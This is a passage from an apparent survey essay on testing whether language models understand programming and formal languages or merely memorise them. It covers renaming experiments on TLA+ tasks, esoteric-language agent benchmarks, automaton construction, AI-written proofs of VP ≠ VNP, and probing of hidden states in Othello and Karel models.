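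Lost memories don't explain most of the drop in accuracy, however. Misleading names suppressed the old answers more than look-alike strings did, so if lost memories were the main cause, misleading names should have lowered accuracy at least as much. Instead, they lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by less than a point, compared with 14 points for look-alike strings. Look-alike strings lowered accuracy most for all four models, probably because they are hard to tell apart.

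Researchers can also check for memorisation by measuring how familiar the original code is to the model. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, had seven models fix bugs in Java programs before and after harmless changes, including renaming and rewriting loops. On an old public collection of bugs, success fell by 4 to 16 points after the changes. On a newer collection that the models were less likely to have seen, the three models tested showed no consistent drop, though that comparison used only 15 to 37 bugs per model.

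For the four models whose token probabilities were available, the drop was largest on the code that was most predictable to each model, which suggests memorisation. For three of them, the drop grew again on the least predictable code, where memorisation is an unlikely cause. Renaming alone rarely did much harm, except to one model. De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in ten attempts on the original code, so part of the drop may be due to chance, as in Haroon and colleagues' test of fault-finding.

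### Names that the task never states

In *ALIAS*, Bisharat and colleagues tested the inference itself. They chose TLA+ because its model checker can confirm that a renamed specification still behaves like the original. Their tasks come from *TLA+-Bench*, a benchmark they described earlier that year (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026). In each task, a language model receives an English description of a system and has to write a TLA+ specification. The model checker then tests the specification with a configuration file, which lists by name the constants to set and the properties to check. The language model never sees this file. The best model passed 16% of the tasks, or 26% when the prompt supplied the names.

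*ALIAS* uses 111 of these tasks. Bisharat and colleagues replaced each author-chosen name with a random one. They kept the names the same length because TLA+ groups some conditions by the column they start in. They changed the names in the descriptions and configuration files to match, but kept most ordinary words. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote five specifications for each version of each task. It was correct on 28.3% with the original names and 18.2% with the random ones. GPT-5 fell from 9.2% to 7.0%. If the drop is due to memorisation, as is usually inferred, memorisation would account for about a third of Opus's success.

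One task describes a barrier, a point that no process may leave until all have reached it. The configuration file requires the names TypeOK and BarrierProperty, but the description mentions neither. A model might guess TypeOK, because many TLA+ authors use it. In the renamed version, the file requires Octvcq and Bvwcdylhaazalut, which nobody could guess. All five specifications that Opus wrote for the renamed version described the right behaviour but failed.

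In 78 of the 111 tasks, the file requires at least one name that the description doesn't state. There are 333 of these hidden names. Opus's score fell from 11.3% to zero on those 78 tasks. On the other 33, it fell from 68.5% to 61.2%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Grading by behaviour

Where SysMoBench used a language model to match names, Bisharat and colleagues wrote a grader that compares what two specifications allow. A behaviour, in TLA+, is a sequence of states, and one specification refines another if every behaviour of the first is also a behaviour of the second. The grader looks for a way to pair the variables and constants of the model's specification with those of the reference, and then checks refinement in both directions:

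- Forward: everything the model's specification allows must also be possible under the reference, and must satisfy the reference's properties.
- Reverse: the model's specification must allow every step that the reference can take.

Suppose the reference describes a clock that goes from 1 to 12 and starts again, without requiring it to keep ticking. A specification in which the hour never changes passes the forward check, because the reference allows the clock to stand still. It fails the reverse check, because the reference allows the step from 1 to 2 and this specification doesn't. A specification that lets the clock jump from 1 to 7 fails the forward check.

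The grader accepted all 90 renamed references it could handle and rejected all 105 altered specifications that had different reachable states. However, it can reject a correct specification that uses two variables where the reference uses one, and its reverse check ignores fairness assumptions.

The table compares the two grades for Opus on those 90 tasks. The name-based figures differ from the earlier ones because they leave out 21 tasks.

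| How the outputs were graded | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 31.8% | 21.3% |
| By behaviour | 38.4% | 35.3% |

Grading by behaviour reduces the drop from about 10 points to about 3 (95% confidence interval from a 7.3-point loss to a 0.9-point gain), so most of the apparent memorisation was an effect of the grading. GPT-5 scored 10.9% with both sets of names.

The name-based grade can also pass specifications that are wrong. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state, and TypeOK is usually an invariant that requires each variable to have a permitted kind of value. The configuration file lists TypeOK as a condition to test, but the checker uses the definition in the model's own output. If the model defines TypeOK as TRUE, this check can't fail. The behaviour-based grade avoids this by using the reference's definitions.

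Many of the passes in *TLA+-Bench* prove little. Of 30 passing outputs from three leading models, nine never left their initial state, and in another nine the checker tested only what kinds of values the variables held. *TLA+-Bench* also applies a stricter test, which replaces each invariant with TRUE and counts the original pass as meaningful only if the new run fails. Only 5 of the 18 outputs it could test met this standard. But replacing an invariant that already holds with TRUE wouldn't normally make a run fail, so even a perfect specification could count as meaningless, which makes this figure poor evidence about the models.

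### Separating memory from the cost of new names

Opus's remaining drop of 3 points could come from memory, from the difficulty of working with random names, or from chance. Its scores alone can't separate these explanations because its training data isn't public. Bisharat and colleagues therefore trained smaller models. They split the 111 tasks into two halves and further trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, one on each half. Both copies also trained on the same 292 other specifications. Each test task was then new to one copy, while the other had seen it three times with its solution.

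For each task, let c be a copy's success rate with the original names and r its rate with the new names. The difference in differences (DiD) is the average over all tasks of

(c − r) for the copy that saw the task − (c − r) for the copy that didn't

The second term estimates what new names cost without the extra training. Subtracting it from the first leaves the part of the drop that goes with having seen the task. Graded by behaviour, the Qwen figures are:

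- drop on seen tasks: 8.2 points
- drop on unseen tasks: 4.9 points
- DiD: 8.2 − 4.9 = 3.3 points

The model that had trained on these tasks dropped 8.2 points, and the copy that hadn't trained on them dropped 60% as much, so memory doesn't explain the whole drop. A tester who had only the first figure would naturally attribute all of it to memory.

The 3.3-point estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 7.3. In the same experiment with Google's Gemma 4 31B, success fell from 22.0% to 17.1% on seen tasks and from 14.0% to 12.7% on unseen ones. The DiD was 3.6 points, and its interval also includes zero.

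The formula assumes that, without memory, new names would lower both groups' scores by the same number of points. But the drop could be larger on seen tasks because the model succeeds more often on them. Gemma lost about 9% of its successes on unseen tasks. Losing 9% of its successes on seen tasks would lower that score by 2 points instead of 1.3, which would leave 2.9 points attributed to memory instead of 3.6. Memory may also explain some of the drop on unseen tasks, because Qwen and Gemma's original training may have included some of these public specifications.

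Renaming can also fail to expose memorisation. Training on a task raised Qwen's success by 7.6 points with the original names and by 4.2 points with the new ones, so over half of the benefit remained. Bisharat and colleagues measured the probability each copy of the model assigned to the reference specification. Renaming removed only about half of the advantage of the copy trained on it. A model can remember the structure of a solution as well as its names, so a similar score after renaming doesn't prove that the model never saw the task.

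### Controls for a renaming test

Before giving a model the renamed task, the tester should run both versions to check that they behave alike. A slip in renaming can easily break a specification. Bisharat and colleagues started with 146 specifications and kept only the 111 whose renamed copies still passed the parser and model checker. The tester should then grade the model's answer by its behaviour, or state in the task every name that the grading requires. In TLA+, though, stating the names also reveals which properties the model should write.

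The tester should try several sets of names that are easy to tell apart, including some that are meaningful but new. In *ALIAS*, Opus scored 37.7% by behaviour with new meaningful names and 39.0% with random ones on the same 61 tasks. This suggests that the random names' lack of meaning didn't lower Opus's score much, although the uncertainty is several points either way. It also helps to ask the model afterwards whether it recognised the task, and to look for unusually short reasoning.

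Random names take up more tokens, so the model needs a high enough token limit to finish. The trained Qwen copies could write only 1,024 tokens, and this limit cut off slightly more of the renamed outputs. However, on the 43 tasks where it cut off no outputs, the drop on unseen tasks was still 9.8 points, so the limit doesn't explain that drop.

Finally, the tester needs tasks that the model can't have seen, in both original and renamed versions, and should run each version several times. Suppose renaming lowers a model's score from 90% to 75% on published rule sets, and from 88% to 78% on newly written rule sets of similar difficulty. The new names then probably account for about 10 of the 15 points lost on the published rule sets, and memorisation may account for the other 5. If the score on the new rule sets also falls by 15 points, the drop on the published ones isn't evidence of memorisation.

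## Setting tasks the model cannot have seen solved

A tester can set a task that has no published solution, rather than use renaming to disguise one the model may have seen in training. A model that succeeds can't have copied the whole answer, though it may have reused parts of other solutions. Failure is harder to interpret, because new tasks are often more difficult as well as less familiar. Two studies from March and June 2026 got nearly opposite results with the same little-used programming languages.

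### The same languages with and without tools

People design esoteric programming languages as puzzles or jokes, and hardly anyone uses them for work. Brainfuck, the best known, has eight commands and no variables. Its memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The commands > and < move the pointer, and + and - change the current cell by one. A comma reads a character and a full stop prints one. Commands in square brackets repeat until the current cell is 0. So [->+<] adds the current cell to the cell on its right. If the two hold 3 and 4, the loop runs three times and leaves 0 and 7.

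*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 short problems in each of five such languages. Each prompt included documentation of the language, and a program had to pass six tests. The languages were Brainfuck; Befunge-98, whose programs are grids that the computer reads in several directions; Whitespace, whose programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks; Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays; and Unlambda, whose programs consist entirely of functions. GitHub lists about 340 times as many projects under Python as under Brainfuck, and over 60,000 times as many as under Shakespeare.

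In Python and JavaScript, the best models solved all 80 problems. In the esoteric languages, they solved between 0 and 11.2%, all from the easiest of four levels. GPT-5.4 reached 11.2%, or nine problems, in Befunge-98 when the researchers ran its programs and showed it the results for up to five rounds. With only the documentation and a single attempt, no model solved more than 6.2% in any of the esoteric languages.

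In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave coding agents the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. An agent could edit files, keep them from one problem to the next, and run programs any number of times. It had three attempts per problem at the hidden tests, and each attempt returned only the number of tests passed. The table shows how many of the 80 problems GPT-5.4 solved in each study.

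| Language | March, best of five ways of prompting | June, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 5 | 79 |
| Befunge-98 | 9 | 80 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 80 |
| Shakespeare | 2 | 80 |

GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% as an agent, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. The other four agents ranged from 66.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 11.3% for Kimi K2.5, although all six score within seven points of each other on SWE-bench Verified.

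The March scores therefore can't mean that GPT-5.4 was unable to use these languages. The clearest case is Whitespace, where much of the difficulty in March seems to have been in typing invisible code. Sharma and Chopra found that models kept adding visible characters to their programs even when told not to, and they attributed the zero scores to a lack of training examples. But some of the March prompts contained three finished Whitespace programs whose titles match problems in the test. A model could have scored 3 out of 80 by copying them, but none did. In June, Opus first wrote an 84-line Python program that turned readable commands such as "push" and "add" into the right spaces and tabs, and it then solved all 80 problems.

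### Programs that write programs

Opus's method is metaprogramming, which means writing a program in a familiar language that outputs a program in the unfamiliar one. Adding two whole numbers in Brainfuck shows why this helps. The short loop above isn't enough, because input arrives as characters, so a typed "5" is stored as 53. Cells also wrap around to 0 after 255, so 200 + 100 comes out as 44. A correct program has to keep each decimal digit in its own cell, carry between digits and handle minus signs, and whoever writes it has to keep track of the pointer's position.

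Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the hidden tests. Although nothing in the prompt suggested it, Opus then wrote a Python library that tracks the pointer and reserves cells for each number. When Opus calls a function to copy or add values, the library works out how many > and < symbols to print. The resulting Brainfuck program was 24,500 characters long and passed all six tests. Opus reused the library on later problems, and GPT-5.4 built a similar one, also without being prompted to.

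When Sharma and colleagues forbade metaprogramming, Opus went from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Befunge-98 scores also fell sharply. The generators didn't have to be written in Python, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust. However, the researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' shell, the tool that runs commands. This also kept the agents from writing other useful scripts, such as one that tests a program on many inputs, which may account for some of the drop.

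Sharma and colleagues also tried to pass the method on to weaker agents. They gave some agents written advice, based on Opus's work, to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits and fix the generator instead of its output. They gave others the same advice and a code library. The Brainfuck library had ready-made functions for arithmetic and printing, while the Befunge-98 library had a simulator. Neither contained a solution to any of the problems. The table shows the number solved out of 80.

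| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | Advice | Advice and library | Befunge-98: no help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice hardly helped any of the agents, so the weaker ones didn't fail merely because they lacked the idea. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use working parts but had trouble building them. Haiku couldn't do much even with working parts.

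### Knowing the rules or avoiding them

The strong agents' success may be evidence that they worked out how the languages behave. A library that writes correct Brainfuck has the language's rules built into it. For example, moving a number to another cell empties the original cell, so a function that copies a number needs a spare cell from which to restore it. In another recorded session, Opus's first generator passed two of the six tests for adding numbers. Without seeing the tests, Opus blamed overflow and negative numbers, and changed how it stored numbers. Opus also solved problems with limited trial and error. When Sharma and colleagues allowed it 30 runs per problem, the largest group of the problems it solved took three runs or fewer.

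But the agents arguably avoided having to think in Brainfuck. Once the addition function works, an agent can call it hundreds of times without considering what the symbols do, and the remaining problems become ordinary Python problems. Sonnet's rise from 12 to 64 fits this account, since the library already handled the hardest part of writing Brainfuck. The Befunge-98 results fit less well, because that library contained no functions for writing code. The agents already had an interpreter, so it isn't obvious why a simulator helped GPT-5.4 mini so much. Perhaps the agent could alter the simulator to show what happened at each step.

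These accounts are compatible. Opus and GPT-5.4 had to know the rules to build the library, which then saved them from applying those rules by hand thousands of times. People who write compilers do the same, and we don't take that as a sign that they don't understand machine code. The models probably scored low under the ban because long programs are hard to keep track of, as in the tests of long program runs. Even so, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems by hand as an agent, compared with 5 in March.

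Changing the rules after an agent has finished its library could show how much of the library it understands, which the final scores can't. Suppose the tester swaps the meanings of > and <. An agent that knows how the library works will go to the function that moves the pointer, and then look for places where it typed the symbols directly. An agent that got the library working by trial and error will have to test every function again.

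### Languages that are hard for people too

Brainfuck's designer made it difficult on purpose, so a low score may reflect the language more than the model. Sharma and Chopra report no human scores. One of them wrote solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation and the interpreter, so those problems are solvable. But that person could run and correct programs, while most of the March prompts that produced the lowest scores allowed only one attempt. Few people could write a program to add two multi-digit numbers in Brainfuck without testing it.

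Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't explain such low scores, since AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries. They conclude that the scarcity of training examples is probably the main cause. Their argument isn't convincing, because a hard proof and a long string of pointer movements are difficult in different ways. Comparing results with and without the ban on metaprogramming is a better test. GPT-5.4 solved 79 problems when it could use a generator and 29 when it couldn't, although it had seen the same amount of Brainfuck in training in both cases. Scarcity may still have contributed. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that separating the causes would take an artificial language of matched complexity and control over how much of it a model sees in training.

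The models have also seen some code in these languages. GitHub has about 2,000 projects tagged as Brainfuck, and the easiest problem, "print Hello World", is the usual first exercise in any language. Sharma and colleagues claim only that the languages are far less common in public code than ordinary ones.

### New problems about finite automata

A finite automaton is a much simpler formal system. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed number of states, and accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. To accept only strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last symbol is a, it has to keep track of the last three symbols, which takes eight states.

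Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 to build such automata. The models answered all 50 questions about definitions correctly. They solved 84–90% of the 90 published construction problems, but only 21–59% of the 180 new ones.

The researchers wrote 60 of the new problems by hand, mostly by combining unusual conditions. For the other 120, they generated random automata and used algebra to derive an expression for the strings that each one accepts. Suppose an automaton starts in state q and returns to q whenever it reads b there, and nothing else leads to q. A string that ends in q is either empty (ε) or another such string followed by b:

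q = ε + qb

Arden's theorem solves equations of the form R = Q + RP. If P doesn't include the empty string, then R = QP\*, where the star means any number of repetitions. Here q = b\*, or any number of b's. Repeating this for the other states gives the full expression, and the model has to build an automaton from it. The tester can make as many new problems as needed and always knows the answer, because each expression is derived from an automaton the tester already has.

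In one of the hand-written problems, the fourth-to-last symbol must be a, and no a may come after "bb". Gemini's automaton tracks the last three symbols and accepts if the first of them is a. This is the solution to the familiar third-to-last problem, with a trap state added for strings that begin with "bb". Gemini seems to have adapted that solution, although it may have just miscounted.

The overall drop is weaker evidence of memorisation, because the new problems were also more difficult. The published problems were mostly standard exercises, whereas Shelat and colleagues rated 41% of the new ones as hard, which for the generated problems meant at least 13 states. Some of the hand-written problems are also hard to interpret, such as a story about a juice company whose owner wants an automaton that recognises flavours.

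The models also had to answer under restrictive conditions. They could output only the finished automaton in a fixed format, and even the "step-by-step" prompts told them not to show their reasoning. The published script limited each answer to 4,000 tokens, and the researchers counted timeouts as failures. When they prompted Gemini to use four standard construction methods, its score rose from 29% to 54%. The new prompt may have given Gemini more chances to be right, but the higher score shows that 29% was not the limit of its ability.

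Hints helped mainly with easier problems. After seeing strings that its automaton got wrong, Grok corrected 85% of its failed easy problems. Of the difficult ones, 39% remained wrong even after the researchers told it exactly where the error was. Slips or misreadings could explain the easy failures, but the difficult ones had a more persistent cause. Testing whether newness itself causes failures would require comparing new and published problems with the same number of states and similar wording.

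### Learning a language from its description

*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave models the kinds of tools people use to learn a new programming language. The language was Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in June 2024. The models could browse and search the official documentation, look up types, run code and submit solutions to public tests. Private tests determined the final score. The table shows the percentage of 155 short programming problems that each model solved.

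| Model | From memory | Repeated searches of the documentation | All the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 47 | 63 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8 | 53 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 66 | 82 |

Claude scored 45% from memory, so even a recent language may not be new to a model. The results for the other two models are more informative. Qwen solved hardly any problems from memory but more than half after reading the documentation, before running any code, so it must have been able to apply much of what it read. It scored 74% with all its tools and 54% without those for running and submitting code. Running code therefore helped considerably, as it did with the Soar rules for the water jug puzzle, but most of the improvement came without it.

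Cangjie is an easier test of understanding than Brainfuck. Like Java, it is statically typed, and the problems are translated from a well-known Python collection. A model that knows the solution in Python mainly has to work out how to write it in Cangjie. With all the tools, Qwen failed on 41 of the 155 problems, and on 30 of these its program didn't compile. When its program did compile, it was usually right. One would expect this if the model was learning new notation for ideas it already had. A test of whether it can learn a new principle would need a manual describing a mechanism that ordinary languages lack, such as the toy system's withdrawal of facts.

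Tests with invented human languages take this approach further. Zimmerman and colleagues decided what following each rule of their languages would look like, then measured whether the models' outputs shifted that way. Each model wrote 50 answers per rule, usually from three differently worded prompts, so that the result didn't depend on one lucky wording. One group of tasks compared mentioning something in the prompt with telling the model to use it. A model that only echoed recent words would behave similarly in both cases, but the models' behavior differed between the two cases.

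Zimmerman and colleagues argue that a model must represent what the instructions mean in order to do this. They oppose the strong "stochastic parrot" claim that models can never do this, so some clear successes are enough for their argument, and weak performance on other rules doesn't refute it. But because the claim they oppose is narrow, a critic could accept their results and still doubt that a model grasps a language's rules well enough to apply them reliably. Zimmerman and colleagues themselves describe abstraction as a matter of degree and don't identify which abstractions the models used.

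### Proofs of open problems

People often care about an open problem in mathematics because no one has solved it. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and noted that both come with Lean versions. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the field's most important of the year so far.

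The conjecture concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a larger table, each product combines one number from every row, with no two from the same column. The permanent is the sum of all possible products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. A table with 20 rows has more than two quintillion products, but a well-known shortcut finds its determinant in a few thousand operations. According to Aaronson's report, the proofs establish that the permanent of a table of ordinary numbers has no comparable shortcut, meaning that for any fixed power of the number of rows, some table sizes need more additions and multiplications than that.

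The problem was still open, so the models couldn't have copied a known proof, though they presumably drew on published definitions and techniques. The conclusion alone would have been almost no evidence of understanding, since a model could have guessed it or repeated what experts expected. The proof is much stronger evidence because every step has to follow logically.

A problem listed as open may already have a published solution that a model could copy. Sharma and Chopra describe an AI system that worked through 700 conjectures marked as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. It dealt with 13 of them, but for eight it had found solutions already in the literature. An overlooked proof of VP ≠ VNP is far less plausible, because specialists had been trying to prove it for decades. The Obfuscated Natural Number Game, by contrast, uses disguised versions of theorems that models have probably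 seen proved many times.

Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and from results already proved. This matters because a long proof can persuade experts and still contain a gap, and language models are good at writing persuasive text. The tester also doesn't need to rely on a second language model as a judge. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, but they can do this by reading the definitions and the final theorem, without following the whole proof.

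Lean doesn't record how a model arrived at a proof, and the model may have made thousands of attempts that Lean rejected. Even over that many attempts, random steps would practically never add up to a proof of this kind, so the achievement isn't just luck. But a released proof shows what a system can do at its best, not how often it succeeds. It is also evidence about only one area of mathematics, and a model that can prove a theorem about permanents may still misread a rule engine whose manual it has just seen.

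Testers can use the same method without a famous conjecture by defining a new rule system in Lean and asking for a proof of something about it. In the toy system, for example, any finite list of rules without "no" conditions eventually stops if the given facts stay the same. Adding a fact can't make these rules' conditions false, so step 4 never withdraws anything and each rule fires at most once. The tester can then ask whether the theorem still holds when rules may contain "no" conditions. It doesn't, and the receipt rule is a counterexample. Lean would reject any proof that assumed derived facts always stay in memory.

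## Looking for the rules inside the model

Neither a proof that Lean accepts nor a correct prediction shows how the model produced it. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. For anyone who thinks, as Block did, that understanding depends on how a system produces its answers, this is the most important evidence. It can also help people who care only about behaviour, if it helps them predict where a model will fail.

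### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a hidden state. Suppose a tester gives a model some toy-system rules and starting facts, and wants to know whether the model has worked out that "free postage" will be in memory when the system stops. The tester would:

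1. Give the model several thousand different cases and record its hidden state at the end of each prompt, always from the same layer.
2. Run the toy system on each case and label the hidden state "present" or "absent".
3. Train the probe on most of these pairs, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. Test the probe on the remaining cases.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number h in the hidden state by a weight w, and answers "present" if

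w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b > 0

Training consists of finding weights, and a constant b, that give the right answers.

If the probe is right 95% of the time, the model may have worked out the result, or the hidden state may contain only a copy of the rules and facts, from which the probe has learned to work out the result itself. A larger probe can do more of this computation.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe has learned the task itself. They gave words random labels and trained a probe to predict them. Random labels don't correspond to anything the model has learned about language, so a probe that predicts them correctly must have learned them itself. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tests, linear probes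 were about as accurate as larger ones and more selective.

### Changing the hidden state

Even a selective probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information, not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the output changes as the rules require. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares this with debugging. A programmer runs a program on two inputs, pauses both at the same line, copies one variable's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first continue. If the first run then produces the second run's output, that variable controls the output.

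In the toy system, suppose one prompt gives the facts "order" and "free postage", so Rule C fires first and adds "prepaid label". A second prompt gives only "order", so Rule B fires and adds "postage due". The tester copies the part of the hidden state that seems to represent whether "free postage" is given from the second run into the first. If the model's answer changes to "postage due", that part of the state affects the answer.

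Copying the whole hidden state would prove much less, because it might carry over the second run's finished answer. The tester should also check that the change does not affect unrelated answers, such as whether there is an order, and that copying a random part of the same size does not change the answer being tested.

Othello-GPT is the best-known network to have passed a test of this kind. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained it on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. They didn't give it the rules or the layout of the board. It still learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, although there are far too many possible games to memorise. Probes could read the position of the discs from its hidden states, and editing those states changed its predictions accordingly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural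 Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing a single layer had some effect but editing several worked better, probably because the network builds up its representation of the board over many layers. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, concluded that seven other language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, also learn the board when trained on the game.

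### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, asked whether a network can learn a programming language's operational semantics by training on programs. They used a subset of Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Their subset has no loops or conditions, so each command produces exactly one new state.

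Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 texts and trained a network with 350 million parameters to predict the next token in them. Each text contained five pairs of grids, followed by a program of six to ten commands that turned the first grid in each pair into the second. The texts never showed the grid between commands. By the end of training, the network wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time when given five new pairs.

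While the network wrote, Jin and Rinard recorded its hidden states and ran the unfinished program to see where the robot was. They trained probes to read the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They then followed how the network developed:

- For the first half of training, it wrote repetitive programs, and about 10% were correct. At one point it answered every task with nine commands to pick up a marker.
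- Until about three-quarters of the way through, its programs became much more varied, but only 25% were correct by the end of this stage.
- In the last quarter, the share of correct programs rose to over 90%.

The probes did worst during the middle stage, then improved along with the programs. This network apparently learned what programs look like before it learned what they do. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) saw something similar in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, where a network had to follow chains of assignments such as a = 5, b = a, c = b. It first answered with random numbers, then favoured assignments near the top of the program, and finally followed the chain.

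The hidden states might have held only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and the Karel probes might have learned to carry out those commands themselves. Jin and Rinard tested this with a symbol swap, applied to the probe instead of the network. They gave the commands new meanings, worked out where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes to read those results from the same hidden states. If the hidden states held only the grids and the commands, the new probes should do as well as the old ones, because a list of commands is equally useful under either set of meanings.

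The table shows the probes' combined accuracy on the three properties. The second column gives the result of "turn right, move" for a robot that starts facing north.

| Meanings of the commands | Where the robot ends up | Linear probe | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One square east, facing east | 63.2% | 79.1% | 82.3% |
| Left and right exchanged | One square west, facing west | 57.3% | 76.7% | 80.6% |
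| All five changed | One square north, facing west | 53.1% | 66.7% | 76.1% |

All the probes did worse with the new meanings. Jin and Rinard conclude that the hidden states contain more than a list of commands, and the results support this but don't show how much more. Changing all five meanings also makes the task harder, because the two marker commands normally don't affect anything the probes read, but under the new meanings every command turns or moves the robot. Exchanging left and right is a fairer comparison because it only mirrors the robot's path, and the loss was then only 1.7 to 5.9 points. But a probe can also work out the mirrored path from the true one, so the loss might be small even if the network tracked the robot perfectly.

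Jin and Rinard also suggest that the network represents what its program will do before it has written the commands. The evidence for this is thin. Two commands ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%, while predicting no change scored 75.6%. One command ahead, the probe scored 79.2% and predicting no change scored 83.9%, although the no-change prediction had the advantage of starting from the robot's true state. Jin and Rinard never edited the hidden states, so their experiment doesn't show that the network used this information to choose its commands.

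### Two rooms and a city map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, look for a model's internal map without inspecting its weights or activations. Their tests apply to systems that can be described as finite automata, and use only the continuations that are possible under the model.

Suppose a robot starts in a hall with a kitchen to its right. R takes it from the hall to the kitchen, L takes it back, and S makes it stay where it is. R isn't allowed in the kitchen, and L isn't allowed in the hall. This automaton has two states, and a model that has learned them should meet two requirements:

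- Compression: "R" and "R S" both lead to the kitchen, so the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: "R" leads to the kitchen and "S" to the hall, so the model should allow L only after "R", and R only after "S".

A model that always continues with S never makes an illegal move, so it gets a perfect score if the tester checks only its next step. It fails on distinction because it treats the two rooms alike. Another model might use only the last command. After "R" it allows L but not R, which is correct. After "R S" it allows both L and R, because S can occur in either room, so it fails on compression.

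In larger systems, two states may allow the same moves for a long time before they differ. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Someone who picks columns at random, without looking at the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore test each pair of states with the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows from the first state and rejects from the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions between states that match the rules.

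Researchers trained networks on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained one network only on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with imaginary traffic delays, and a third on random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression, precision | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
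|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with delays | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. A probe could nearly always read the current intersection from the network's hidden state. Yet when two routes reached the same intersection and had the same destination, the network usually allowed different continuations after each.

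Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that best fitted the routes each network produced. Even the map from the random-walk network had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Occasional errors didn't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The faulty maps mattered when there were detours. When 1% of turns were randomly replaced with other legal turns, the shortest-route network completed 69% of its journeys, down from 99%. When 10% were replaced, it completed 8%. The random-walk network still completed all its journeys at 10%, despite scoring only 50% for compression, so a poor compression score doesn't always lead to failure. The shortest-route networks' low recall is partly a result of their training. They had never seen a legal but wasteful turn, so they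 reasonably gave such turns very low probabilities, which the test counts as rejections.

Vafa and colleagues gave similar tests to eight large language models, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which clues could be added, and it scored 21% for compression. A Qwen model had the best compression score, 53%. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models were common.

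### Learning a new task from the same states

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network uses a system's states when it learns something new. In the two-room example, the tester labels the hall 1 and the kitchen 0, trains the network further on a few sequences labelled by the room they end in, and has it label others. If it has learned that "S" gets 1, it should also give 1 to "R L", which ends in the hall too. The tester repeats this with many random labellings and measures how often the network treats sequences that end in the same state alike and distinguishes those that end in different states.

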